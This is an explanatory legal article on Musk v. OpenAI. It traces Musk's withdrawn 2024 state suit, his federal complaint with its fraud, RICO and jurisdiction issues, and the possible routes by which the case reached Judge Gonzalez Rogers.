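# How Musk v. OpenAI came before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in federal court

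## The state-court suit of February 2024 and its withdrawal

In the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, a co-founder of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, accused the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. He first sued in state court in San Francisco on February 29, 2024, and withdrew that suit in June. On August 5 he filed a new suit in federal court, and the case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland.

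OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs of its board. According to Musk's *Complaint* (2024), he gave it more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020; AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* puts the figure at about $38 million. He left the board in February 2018. Chan, Beaty and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman is ‘perverting’ OpenAI’s mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* (2024) that OpenAI's stated reason was a possible conflict with his car company Tesla, which was hiring its own AI researchers. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take money from investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and obtained an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology in 2020. Goldman and Fung wrote in *Elon Musk sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman for breach of contract* (2024) that the partnership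 was worth $13 billion by the time Musk sued.

The United States has separate state and federal courts. California's trial courts, called superior courts, can hear almost any kind of dispute. Federal courts can generally hear a private suit only if it includes a claim under federal law, or if it is between citizens of different states and involves more than $75,000. (A claim is one legal ground for relief. Most complaints contain several, and a plaintiff can win on one and lose on the rest.) Each system also has its own procedures, including those for assigning cases to judges.

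### The complaint of February 29, 2024

Musk filed his first suit in state court, not in federal court as Wikipedia states. The complaint has the filing stamp of the San Francisco Superior Court and the number CGC-24-612746, and all five of its claims rest on state law. Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI's nonprofit parent and seven affiliated companies, but not Microsoft, although much of the complaint is about Microsoft.

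The first claim was breach of contract. Musk alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015 with two terms. The new laboratory would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity, not for a company trying to maximize profits. It would also be open-source, meaning it would publish its technology and hold back only for safety reasons, never for commercial ones. In return, Musk said, he supplied money, research advice and help with recruiting, including the phone call that persuaded the Google scientist Ilya Sutskever to join.

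The second claim, promissory estoppel, was a fallback in case the contract claim failed. It allows a court to enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on the promise, lost something by doing so, and would otherwise suffer an injustice. The third claim was breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that people owe when they look after money or property for others. Musk cited section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code, which requires a charity to use donations for the purposes for which it sought them. In the fourth claim, unfair competition, he alleged that OpenAI had solicited gifts from him and others on a false pretense. In the fifth, he asked for an accounting, a court order making the defendants show what they had done with the donations, since only they had the records.

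Musk dated the breach to 2023. In March of that year OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful language model, without publishing its design, and charged for access. Musk alleged that OpenAI had in effect handed the model to Microsoft. In November the nonprofit's directors fired Altman, then took him back within days after pressure from Microsoft, among others, and most of them resigned. Musk also alleged that Altman had picked their replacements and that Microsoft now had a seat on the board. His pleading was inconsistent about that seat. In the contract claim he wrote that Microsoft occupied "a seat" on the board, but earlier in the same document he described it as an observer seat.

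These events mattered to Musk's case because Microsoft's license covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI. Musk argued that a board beholden to Altman and Microsoft would never declare that it had. He therefore asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and so fell outside the license, and to rule similarly on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project he knew of only from press reports.

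Musk's evidence on GPT-4 consisted mainly of exam results, such as a score in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, and a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers called the model an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Neither the word "incomplete" nor the definition of AGI helps him much. The complaint introduces AGI as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human," but it also quotes OpenAI's stricter wording, a highly autonomous system that outperforms people "at most economically valuable work." A model could meet the first definition without meeting the second, and OpenAI gave the second alongside its public account of the license.

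Musk also asked for specific performance, an order to carry out a contract as agreed. This would have required OpenAI to keep making its research public and barred it from using the nonprofit's assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or anyone else in particular. He also demanded a jury trial, the return of money the defendants had received through unfair practices, and damages, which he promised to give to charity.

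### OpenAI's answer and the documents

OpenAI replied within a week. "There is no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk," its lawyers wrote on March 6 in *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024). Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and the lawyers described him as a competitor who wanted to benefit from an enterprise he had abandoned. OpenAI also published some of his old emails, which indicated that he had once favored dropping the nonprofit structure himself, Hetzner reported in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk* (2024). OpenAI's lawyers added that he had wanted to control the resulting company.

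Musk never produced a single signed document called the Founding Agreement, but that did not necessarily defeat his claim. California enforces oral contracts and contracts implied by conduct, and several papers read together can also form an agreement. The law does require consent, terms definite enough to enforce, and consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange for what it gets. Musk said the agreement was "memorialized" in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and in years of correspondence, so his theory depends on what those papers contain.

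The certificate, filed in Delaware on December 8, 2015, supports the nonprofit half of the theory. It commits the corporation to charitable purposes, dedicates its property to them "irrevocably," and forbids any private person to profit from its assets. Its support on open source is weaker, because the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable," which leaves the corporation a lot of discretion. It does not mention AGI. Its larger weakness for Musk is that it contains no promise to him. Only the incorporator, Jonathan Levy, signed it, and Musk's name does not appear. The certificate also provides that the corporation shall have no members, who in some nonprofits hold rights somewhat like those of shareholders.

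The best evidence of a bargain is an email exchange from June 24, 2015. Altman sent Musk a proposal for an AI laboratory in which a foundation would own whatever the researchers built and use it for everyone's benefit. Musk answered, "Agree on all." The exchange somewhat resembles an offer and acceptance, but the passages Musk quoted from the email include nothing about publishing the technology, and a foundation could own the technology and still keep it secret. In those passages, Altman also did not ask Musk for a sum of money in return for a commitment. The exchange also took place before Brockman joined the discussions and five months before OpenAI, Inc. existed, yet Musk brought the contract claim against every defendant, including six companies that by his own account were formed between 2018 and 2023.

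Correspondence from 2017 comes closer to an exchange. When Brockman and others proposed becoming a for-profit company, Musk told them to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk then gave about $3.5 million in 2018 and a similar amount in 2019. This is decent evidence that he relied on an assurance, which helps the promissory estoppel claim more than the contract claim. If a binding agreement had existed since 2015, he would have had less reason to demand a new commitment in 2017. He had also made most of his donations by then, or was about to, giving over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019, the year of his last donation mentioned here, and Musk wrote to Altman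 that year asking him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. He evidently knew about the change, which bears on the time limit on which he eventually lost at trial.

Musk's promissory estoppel claim alleged that he gave money "on the condition that OpenAI would remain a non-profit." OpenAI's lawyers therefore overstated their case when they wrote that he nowhere alleged that his early donations were conditional on a particular business plan. He did, however, lack a document from the time of the early gifts that set out the condition.

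Lawyers outside the case tended to separate the strength of Musk's grievance from the strength of his contract. Calderón Gómez, a law professor, told Fortune (2024) that Musk would have "a very strong case" if he had such an agreement. Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn Law School doubted that he was entitled to bring the third claim, about the nonprofit's duties, at all. She told Chan and colleagues that such suits can generally be brought only by other directors or a state attorney general, since otherwise every disappointed donor could sue a charity over how it was run. Her objection would hold even if everything Musk said about OpenAI's change of direction were true.

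On March 27 OpenAI filed a demurrer, the California equivalent of a federal motion to dismiss, which asks the court to throw out a complaint because its allegations, even if true, describe no violation of the law. Its lawyers argued that the agreement was "make-believe" and also attacked the fiduciary and unfair-competition claims. Law360's *‘Make Believe’ Can’t Form Basis Of Lawsuit, OpenAI Says* (2024) summarized a further objection, that the complaint was so vague that everyone had to guess what it alleged. OpenAI also filed a motion to strike, which would have removed the requests for rulings on AGI even if other parts of the suit survived. According to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, OpenAI argued that courts decide actual disputes and should not speculate about a technology still in development. Musk answered that on this reasoning OpenAI could avoid review forever by describing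 its technology as unfinished.

In April Musk opposed the demurrer on two grounds. He cited an earlier case in which the terms of a corporate charter had supported a contract claim, and he argued that the existence of the agreement was a disputed fact to be settled after both sides had exchanged evidence. The second argument had some merit, because a judge ruling on a demurrer must accept the facts the plaintiff alleges, though not his bare legal conclusions, and generally cannot weigh outside evidence such as the emails OpenAI had published. For this reason Joe Dworetzky, a former litigator who covered the case for Local News Matters, thought a judge was unlikely to end the suit entirely. He expected a judge to narrow it or let Musk amend it. Even if the suit had survived the demurrer, Musk would still have faced the gaps in the documents at trial.

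### Complex designation and the challenge to Judge Schulman

OpenAI first denied the agreement in a filing that was formally a request about who should manage the case. Rule 3.400 of the California Rules of Court defines a complex case as one that needs "exceptional judicial management" to spare the court and the parties unnecessary burdens. Judges consider, among other things, whether a case will involve difficult and time-consuming motions, many witnesses or documents, many separately represented parties, related cases in other courts, or long supervision after judgment. In San Francisco, a specialist judge handles a complex case from beginning to end.

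OpenAI gave three reasons for calling the case complex. It planned to attack the complaint early and expected many motions. It also expected fights over discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, because a direct competitor would be asking for its confidential records and technology. Finally, it argued that if Musk won the orders he wanted, a judge would have to supervise OpenAI's conduct for years. OpenAI could consistently call the suit both frivolous and complex, despite some tension between the two, because a weak suit can still create a lot of work for a court.

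Musk opposed OpenAI's request to have the case designated complex. Jason Lohr, a San Francisco lawyer not involved in the case, told Gazetteer SF in *Elon vs. OpenAI* that Musk wanted to present a simple story in which OpenAI had failed to do what it said it would do, while OpenAI wanted to get into the details. (Local News Matters incorrectly reported that the defendants opposed the designation.) On April 18 the court declared the case complex and assigned it for all purposes to Judge Ethan Schulman, one of two San Francisco judges then handling such cases. The change pushed the hearing on the demurrer from April into the summer.

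Schulman had been an appellate lawyer before he joined the bench in 2013. He had handled cases against prominent defendants, including one in which he found that Uber and Lyft broke state law by classifying their drivers as contractors. Lohr considered him "sharp, pragmatic, and thorough" and thought Musk would probably defeat the demurrer.

On May 3, Musk's lawyers filed *Plaintiff Elon Musk’s Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman* (2024) under section 170.6 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, which lets each side replace a judge once without proving bias. A party or its lawyer must swear that the judge is too prejudiced to give a fair trial, but does not have to give examples. The other side gets no hearing on whether the accusation is true. If the motion is on time and in the proper form, the judge must give up the case. Federal procedure has no equivalent, and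 a party in federal court must state facts that show bias.

The main constraint is the deadline. When a court has assigned one judge to a case for all purposes, a party who has already appeared must file within 15 days of receiving notice of the assignment. Musk filed his motion on the fifteenth day, counting from April 18. One of his lawyers, Iian Jablon, supplied the sworn statement. It repeats the wording of the statute and gives no facts about Schulman, so it is not evidence that the judge was biased and does not show what Musk's lawyers disliked about him.

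Schulman stepped aside on Monday, May 6, because a valid challenge left him no discretion. The Local News Matters headline, *Judge assigned to handle Musk AI litigation abruptly disqualifies himself*, wrongly suggests a personal decision. It is unclear who replaced him, though the new judge never ruled on the demurrer. The other complex-case judge was the natural candidate, but press accounts of the following month's events refer only to an unnamed Superior Court judge.

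### The withdrawal

On June 11, 2024, Musk's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the entire case. Robins-Early, in *Elon Musk abruptly withdraws lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2024), noted that nothing had suggested they would do so, and that only a month earlier they had had a judge removed. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Musk could sue again on the same grounds. CryptoSlate's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI* lists two court entries from that day, the dismissal and a notice that it had taken effect.

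Musk withdrew the suit one day before a scheduled hearing on OpenAI's demurrer. Scarcella, in *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024), reported for Reuters that a judge was ready to hear the demurrer on Wednesday, June 12, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk Drops Suit Accusing OpenAI of Marring Founding Mission* (2024) gives the same account. TechForge (2024) instead described the Wednesday event as an informal conference about discovery. Both accounts may be partly right, since a court can deal with several matters on one date. AP's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation* reports that the court held a status hearing that Wednesday and that nobody appeared for Musk.

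Musk's lawyers gave no reason in their filing and did not respond to reporters. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) noted that the filing also did not indicate whether the parties had settled. Others commented on the suit's prospects and Musk's motives, but none claimed to know why he withdrew it when he did. ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation* noted that most legal experts had thought the claims unlikely to succeed. That would make withdrawing sensible, but it does not establish that this was Musk's motive. Some observers had doubted from the start that Musk's main aim was to win. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, told Chan and colleagues that Musk was partly trying to establish his place in the history of AI. Mark Lemley of Stanford, who said he had no inside knowledge, suggested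 to Gazetteer SF that the suit might help xAI to raise money and hold back a stronger rival. xAI had raised $6 billion in May, the month before the withdrawal.

Whatever Musk's motive, the timing had a legal advantage. A plaintiff in California can normally withdraw a suit at will before trial, but the state's courts have held that this right ends once a judge sustains a demurrer without permission to amend. By withdrawing on June 11, Musk avoided any risk of such a ruling on June 12. No judge had ruled that the Founding Agreement did not exist or limited what he could plead next. He could choose new claims and lawyers and a different court, and he filed in federal court 55 days later.

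## The federal complaint of August 2024

Musk sued again on August 5, 2024, repeating most of the history from his February state suit. He had first accused OpenAI's leaders of breaking an agreement, but he now alleged that Altman and Brockman had never meant to keep it. He called the nonprofit "hot-air philanthropy" and said it was used to lure money and scientists to a start-up that could not otherwise have competed with Google.

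Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, of a firm in Malibu, replaced Musk's previous lawyers, Irell & Manella. Their 83-page complaint made 15 claims against 24 named defendants, up from five claims and ten defendants in his earlier suit. Musk sued Altman, Brockman, the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc., and 21 for-profit affiliates, but again not Microsoft. By his own account, two of the affiliates, OpenAI, L.P. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC, were the same company before and after a conversion in 2023.

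Musk added accusations of self-dealing, alleging mostly from press reports that Altman had steered OpenAI into deals with companies in which Altman held stakes. One was Reddit, and a rise in its share price after the deal added $69 million to the value of Altman's holding. Musk also cited reports from June 2024 that Altman was considering turning OpenAI into an entirely for-profit company.

### The fifteen claims

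| Type | Claims, with their numbers in the complaint | Counterpart in the state suit |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Promissory fraud (1), constructive fraud (2), aiding and abetting fraud (3) | None by name |
| Racketeering | RICO (4), RICO conspiracy (5) | None |
| Contract and related claims | Express contract (6), implied-in-fact contract (7), good faith and fair dealing (8), unjust enrichment (9), interference with contract (14) | Breach of contract |
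| Advertising and competition | Federal false advertising (10), unfair competition (11), California false advertising (12) | Unfair competition |
| Duties to donors | Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty (13) | Breach of fiduciary duty |
| Declaration | A ruling that Microsoft's license is void or does not cover GPT-4 and later models (15) | A requested remedy, not a separate claim |

Musk dropped the promissory estoppel claim and sought an accounting as one of his remedies rather than as a separate claim. He now brought the contract claim only against Altman and the nonprofit instead of every defendant. He no longer sued Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit directly for breach of fiduciary duty, and accused only the affiliates of helping them breach their duties. He used the same California statute on charitable donations to support the new constructive fraud claim.

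Promissory fraud fits the new story best. It requires a promise that the speaker did not intend to keep, made to induce someone to act, and a loss to the person who relied on it. It does not require a binding contract, so it avoided some of the gaps in Musk's documents, and it allows punitive damages. But it is hard to prove what Altman and Brockman intended in 2015, and the California Supreme Court held in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985) that breaking a promise is not enough to prove that it was false when made.

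Musk's evidence of intent was thin. He wrote that Brockman "essentially admitted" the plan in an email of November 22, 2015. In it, Brockman said he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group, and that this was "the best way to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution." The email shows that Brockman saw a practical advantage in neutrality, but he could have seen that advantage and still meant OpenAI to be neutral.

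Another email in the complaint hurts Musk's case. On May 25, 2015, Altman proposed a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. Musk quoted those words in his account of the facts but cut them from the fraud claim, where the sentence ends at "nonprofit." Altman had evidently told Musk from the beginning that people might make a lot of money from the project, although that is not the same as telling him that investors would.

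Claim 15 had a different problem, because Microsoft was not a party to the case. Musk wanted the court to cancel Microsoft's license, or failing that to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later models were AGI and fell outside the license. Under Rule 19 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court generally should not cancel a contract unless both parties to it are in the case.

### The grounds for federal jurisdiction

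A plaintiff in federal court must state why the court has power to hear the case. Musk gave three grounds in a single paragraph.

He began with federal-question jurisdiction, which rests on claims under federal law. Three of his claims qualify: the two under RICO, the federal racketeering statute, and the one under the Lanham Act, which among other things prohibits false advertising. He also cited the Declaratory Judgment Act, but that statute only gives courts a remedy to use in cases they can already hear, as the Supreme Court held in *Skelly Oil v. Phillips Petroleum* (1950). (The paragraph also gives the wrong title number for that act and cites RICO's section on venue instead of the section that lets private parties sue. Neither slip matters much.)

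The Lanham Act claim was an awkward fit. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited such suits to plaintiffs who suffer commercial harm to their sales or reputation. Musk sued as an individual, without his company xAI. He alleged that OpenAI's false claims to be an open nonprofit had damaged his reputation by association and made it harder for him to recruit AI scientists, but he named no scientist who had turned him down for this reason.

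Eleven of the 15 claims arise under state law. Musk brought them in federal court under supplemental jurisdiction, which covers state claims that belong to the same dispute as a federal one. Under *United Mine Workers v. Gibbs* (1966), the claims must share a "common nucleus of operative fact." These did, since nearly all of them concern the same promises and donations. But if a judge dismisses all the federal claims early, she may decline to keep the state ones, and the plaintiff may have to start again in state court.

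Musk therefore had a reason to also plead diversity jurisdiction, which covers suits between citizens of different states. It would have let the court hear the state claims without any federal claim, but only if no defendant shared his state of citizenship. The suit met the $75,000 minimum for the amount in dispute. Musk is a citizen of Texas, and he alleged that Altman and Brockman lived permanently in California. A corporation is a citizen of the states where it is incorporated and has its main office, so OpenAI, Inc. is a citizen of Delaware and California.

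The affiliates are harder because none is a corporation. Fifteen are limited liability companies (LLCs) and six are limited partnerships. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *Johnson v. Columbia Properties Anchorage* (2006) that an LLC is a citizen of every state where its owners, called members, are citizens. The Supreme Court had adopted the same rule for limited partnerships and their partners in *Carden v. Arkoma Associates* (1990). If a member is itself an LLC, the court must look at that company's members too, and so on until it reaches people or corporations.

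For most of the affiliates, Musk pleaded only where they were formed and where they did business, which does not establish their citizenship. He named members for four of the LLCs, but did not completely trace the membership of any of them. OpenAI Global, for example, belongs to Microsoft and OAI Corporation, LLC. OAI Corporation belongs to OpenAI Holdings, which belongs to Aestas, LLC and "various individuals" whom Musk did not identify. If any of those individuals was a citizen of Texas, diversity jurisdiction failed.

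The complaint did not adequately plead diversity jurisdiction, although diversity may have existed. Outsiders have trouble getting private companies' ownership records, and federal law allows a plaintiff to correct defective allegations of jurisdiction. The defect did not matter immediately, because the RICO and Lanham Act claims were enough to bring the case in federal court. But it made those claims more important, since the state claims had no other secure basis for staying there.

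### The racketeering claim

Congress passed RICO in 1970 to fight organized crime, but it also lets private parties sue. A plaintiff who proves a violation can recover three times the loss, plus attorneys' fees. Musk sued under section 1962(c), which prohibits running an enterprise through a pattern of racketeering, and section 1962(d), which prohibits conspiring to do so.

Musk alleged that the nonprofit was the RICO enterprise. RICO requires the defendant to be distinct from the enterprise, so he brought these claims against Altman, Brockman and the affiliates, but not against OpenAI, Inc. He alleged that these defendants had infiltrated the nonprofit and used it for their own profit. Altman was its chief executive and Brockman a senior officer, so this element was probably the easiest to plead.

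Musk alleged wire fraud as the crime underlying his RICO claims. Wire fraud is the use of interstate electronic communications to carry out a scheme to get money or property by deception. He listed eight sets of communications between May 2015 and March 2019, including Altman's proposals for the laboratory, a draft of OpenAI's charter and the announcement of its for-profit arm. These would count as crimes only if they were part of a fraudulent scheme, so the RICO claims depended on the same weak evidence of intent as the promissory fraud claim.

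A pattern requires at least two such crimes within ten years. The Supreme Court added in *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989) that the crimes must be related and must either extend over a substantial period or threaten to continue. Musk argued that the scheme did both, since it had run since March 2015 and OpenAI was still forming new companies. But in *Sever v. Alaska Pulp* (1992), the Ninth Circuit found no pattern in several acts that all served to impoverish one man. Perhaps with this problem in mind, Musk alleged that the scheme had also deceived other donors, OpenAI's scientists and the public, though he gave far less detail about them than about himself.

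Finally, RICO requires an injury to the plaintiff's business or property. Musk's injury was the loss of the money he had donated. A donor who is tricked into giving money loses property, even though he never expected it back. The complaint lists every transfer from May 2016 to September 2020, for a total of $44,563,500. Tripled, that comes to $133,690,500. Including the Tesla cars he donated, which he valued at $248,295, raises the tripled figure to $134,435,385. These sums are small next to his demand that the defendants hand over all gains traceable to his contributions. He valued OpenAI's whole network at $100 billion.

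The dates of the donations create another difficulty, because the time limit for a civil RICO claim is four years and only two of the listed payments, totaling $580,000, fell within the four years before Musk sued. Tripled, they would yield only $1.74 million. To recover the rest, he had to show that he could not reasonably have discovered his injury earlier, and he alleged throughout the complaint that the defendants had concealed their conduct. Yet he also wrote that Altman had emailed him a draft announcement of the for-profit arm on March 6, 2019. He gave another $5.51 million after that. The draft is further evidence that he knew of the change in 2019, though he could answer that it reassured him, because it put OpenAI's mission ahead of returns to investors.

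Musk did not give up the theory quickly. Both RICO claims were still in his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the following May.

### The choice of federal court

Musk gave no reason in the complaint for leaving state court, and he could have brought his new claims there. State courts can hear Lanham Act claims and, as the Supreme Court held in *Tafflin v. Levitt* (1990), RICO claims. But if he had filed the same complaint in San Francisco Superior Court, OpenAI could have moved the case to federal court because of the federal claims. The most likely explanation is that his new lawyers wanted to use RICO and saw little point in starting in a court where the case might not stay.

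Federal court may have offered Musk other advantages, but these are also inferences. It gave him a new judge and new procedures after a state suit that had gone badly. It was also the only place he could bring the federal antitrust claims he added in November, although nothing in the August complaint indicates that he had already planned them.

The move also had disadvantages for Musk. A federal civil jury must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, while in California's courts nine of 12 jurors are enough. Under Rule 41, if a plaintiff has already dropped a claim once, in state or federal court, dropping it again by simple notice counts as losing it on the merits. Musk had dropped his state suit in June, so he could not do the same in federal court without giving up the claims that had carried over.

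### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

On October 8, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss the complaint, calling it part of Musk's "increasingly blusterous campaign to harass OpenAI for his own competitive advantage" (Los Angeles Times, 2024). *OpenAI Calls Musk's Fraud, RICO Suit A Harassing Biz Move* (Albarazi, 2024) quoted a similar charge, that Musk had been using the courts "for an edge" since he founded a rival company. Such accusations may affect how a judge sees a case, but they are not a legal defense, because a competitor can have a valid claim.

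On the contract claims, OpenAI argued that the 2015 emails were informal, early discussions that created no binding commitments, according to CryptoSlate. It had made largely the same argument in the state suit. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim*, quoted its lawyers calling what remained the "carcass of the 'Founding Agreement.'" The complaint gives OpenAI some support, because it shows that when Altman first proposed the laboratory in May 2015, Musk replied only that it was "Probably worth a conversation." Musk's better argument was that he committed his money in November 2015, after months of such exchanges, on the condition that OpenAI would be an open nonprofit, though he still had no document setting out that condition.

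OpenAI also attacked the fraud claims, and Hetzner noted that Musk would carry the burden of proving them. Rule 9(b) requires a complaint to describe a fraud in detail, including who said what and when. Musk's list of dated emails met much of that requirement. A plaintiff may allege intent in general terms but must still give facts that make the fraud plausible, and Musk's case was weaker on that point. OpenAI's lawyers used the words "preposterous," "hyperbolic" and "incoherent" against the unfair-competition claim and various others, as Mealey's reported in *Altman Fires Back At Musk In Suit Over OpenAI’s Purpose* (2024).

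On November 14, Musk replaced the August complaint with an amended one, before any judge had ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss. In federal court, an amended complaint generally makes a pending motion to dismiss the old one moot, so OpenAI had to file a new motion against a longer list of claims.

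## How the case was assigned to Judge Gonzalez Rogers

Musk asked for a judge in San Francisco, and his August complaint has a San Francisco case number, but the case ended up with Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. Press accounts do not include the date of the change or the reason for it, though several reasons are possible under the court's rules.

### Random assignment

Federal law lets each court with more than one judge decide how to divide its cases. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* supports random assignment, because it deters litigants from shopping for a judge and keeps courts from picking judges for their perceived abilities. (The Judicial Conference sets policy for the federal courts.)

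Musk filed in the Northern District of California, the federal trial court for the San Francisco Bay Area and the coast to its north and south. The court's *General Order No. 44*, in its 2018 version, requires the clerk to assign cases "blindly and at random" with an automated system. The system sorts new cases into categories and gives each active judge roughly the same number from each category. It also adjusts for cases that later move from one judge to another. It must be secure enough that nobody can reasonably predict an assignment, and it must record every assignment and reassignment.

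### The divisions and the two case numbers

Most cases stay in the part of the district where they arose. The court has four divisions, in San Francisco, Oakland, San Jose and Eureka, and every complaint must include a paragraph on which division the case belongs in. Musk asked for San Francisco because many of the events had happened in San Francisco County, which that division serves. But under Rule 3-2(d) of the Northern District of California's *Civil Local Rules* (October 2025 edition), cases from San Francisco and six other counties go to either the San Francisco or the Oakland division. Musk therefore had no right to a San Francisco judge, and an Oakland judge could be assigned his case without any special reason.

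The clerk draws from judges across the whole district for some kinds of case, including antitrust and intellectual property but not racketeering. The court lists Musk's suit under racketeering. He did not add his antitrust claims until November, so they cannot have affected the original draw.

The case was first numbered 3:24-cv-04722. The 3 stands for San Francisco, 24 for the year, "cv" for civil, and 04722 for the case's place in that year's sequence of civil cases. The number later became 4:24-cv-04722-YGR. The 4 stands for Oakland, and YGR are the judge's initials, which lawyers must include on their filings. The middle of the number stayed the same because it was still the same lawsuit. Other cases on the Northern District of California's public *Cases of Interest* list are numbered the same way. For example, *Pampena v. Musk*, a securities suit before Judge Charles R. Breyer in San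 Francisco, is number 3:22-cv-05937-CRB.

The list gives August 5, 2024, as the filing date of Musk's case against OpenAI, but not when or why the case number changed. Local News Matters' *Before the bell rings* (2026) reports only that the case was "ultimately assigned" to Gonzalez Rogers. She had it by December 30, 2024, when Delaware's attorney general asked her for permission to file a brief.

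Gonzalez Rogers may have been the first judge to get the case, even though its number changed. A new case can apparently have a number before it has a judge. When OpenAI filed a trademark suit in the same court in August 2023, the court assigned a judge about two hours after the complaint, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, a site that republishes court records. Musk's complaint has a number but no judge's initials, as one would expect of a document filed before a judge was assigned. The 3 in that number may reflect the division he asked for.

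It is also possible that a judge in San Francisco had the case briefly before the clerk reassigned it. The clerk would have needed a ground in the court's rules, such as a party's refusal of a magistrate judge, a judge's withdrawal, a transfer between divisions for convenience, or a connection to an earlier case.

### Whether a party declined a magistrate judge

The district judges of each federal court appoint its magistrate judges for eight-year terms. The president appoints district judges, such as Gonzalez Rogers, who have no fixed term. The Northern District includes magistrate judges in the random draw for most new civil cases, but one can handle a whole case, including the trial, only if every party consents.

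In its guide for litigants, *Consenting to the Jurisdiction of a Magistrate Judge*, the Northern District of California asks parties to decide whether to consent by the first case management conference, about 100 days after filing. In Musk's case that would have been around mid-November. If any party refuses, the clerk reassigns the case to a district judge, normally at random. The chief judge, Richard Seeborg, encourages parties to consent, partly because a magistrate judge is less likely to postpone a civil trial to make room for a criminal one.

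Neither the court's list nor the press coverage indicates that the case was assigned to a magistrate judge, or that anyone refused one. A refusal would not have been surprising, since any one of the 24 named defendants could have blocked a magistrate judge.

In July 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas S. Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's firing, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). His role is not evidence about how the case was originally assigned, because a district judge can send disputes over evidence to a magistrate judge without the parties' consent.

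OpenAI's trademark suit reached Gonzalez Rogers after the clerk first assigned it to Hixson, a magistrate judge. OpenAI filed its form accepting or declining him on August 25, 2023, and the defendant company filed its own on September 18. Seven minutes later, the clerk announced a random reassignment to a district judge. The standard notice did not identify which party, if any, had declined him.

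Outsiders often have to infer why a case moved to a different judge. When Apple's 2026 suit against OpenAI moved from a magistrate judge to a district judge, 9to5Mac used the timing of a form that was not yet public to infer that Apple had declined the magistrate judge.

### The trademark case

When Musk filed, Gonzalez Rogers already had a suit in which OpenAI accused Open Artificial Intelligence, Inc. and a man named Guy Ravine of trademark infringement, among other things. The court can assign related cases to the same judge.

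Under Rule 3-12, two cases are related only if they concern substantially the same parties, property, transaction or event, and separate judges would be likely to duplicate a lot of work or reach conflicting results. A party who believes two cases are related must file a motion in the lower-numbered case, and the judge in that case decides. Another judge can also refer the question to that judge. Gonzalez Rogers would therefore have decided herself whether Musk's case was related to the trademark suit.

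The two cases do not fit the definition well. OpenAI, Inc. is a party to both, but Musk, Altman and Brockman are not parties to the trademark suit, and Ravine is not a party to Musk's. The trademark suit is about who may use a name, while Musk's is about promises to a donor. The overlap is small, though both might require some history of OpenAI's founding.

The judge's best-known earlier case, *Epic Games v. Apple*, was much more closely related to her existing work than Musk's was. iMore's *Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple already has a new judge* reported that she was handling two similar antitrust cases against Apple when the court reassigned Epic's suit to her. Press accounts of Musk's case mention no motion to relate it to the trademark suit, and random assignment could have given her both.

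### The rule on refiled cases

Musk had already dropped one lawsuit about the same events, and the Northern District of California has a rule to stop people from refiling cases to change judges. Under Local Rule 3-3, anyone who refiles a dismissed case must file a motion to determine whether it is related to the old one. A judge can then send the new case to the judge who had the original, and the court can punish a party who refiled to get a different judge.

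The rule probably does not cover Musk's state suit, even though it refers to "any civil action." The motion has to follow Rule 3-12, which covers cases that are or were pending "in this District." A federal court also cannot transfer a case to a state judge such as Schulman.

The Northern District of California's *Local Rule 3-13* supports this reading. It requires notice of an overlapping case "pending in any other federal or state court," so the drafters mentioned state courts when they wanted to include them. That rule did not apply to Musk either, because his state suit was no longer pending in August.

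A case that begins in state court can count as related once it reaches federal court. In *Order Relating Cases* (2013), Gonzalez Rogers found that an eviction suit first filed in state court was related to a case she already had. Musk's state suit never moved to federal court, so it had no federal case number or federal judge.

California's rule is broader. *Part 4 · Parties and Actions* of the state's court rules requires a party to give notice of related cases in any state or federal court in California, even if they have ended. If Musk had sued again in San Francisco Superior Court, he would have had to report the February suit, and the court could have considered assigning the new case to the same judge.

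### The parties' power to remove a judge

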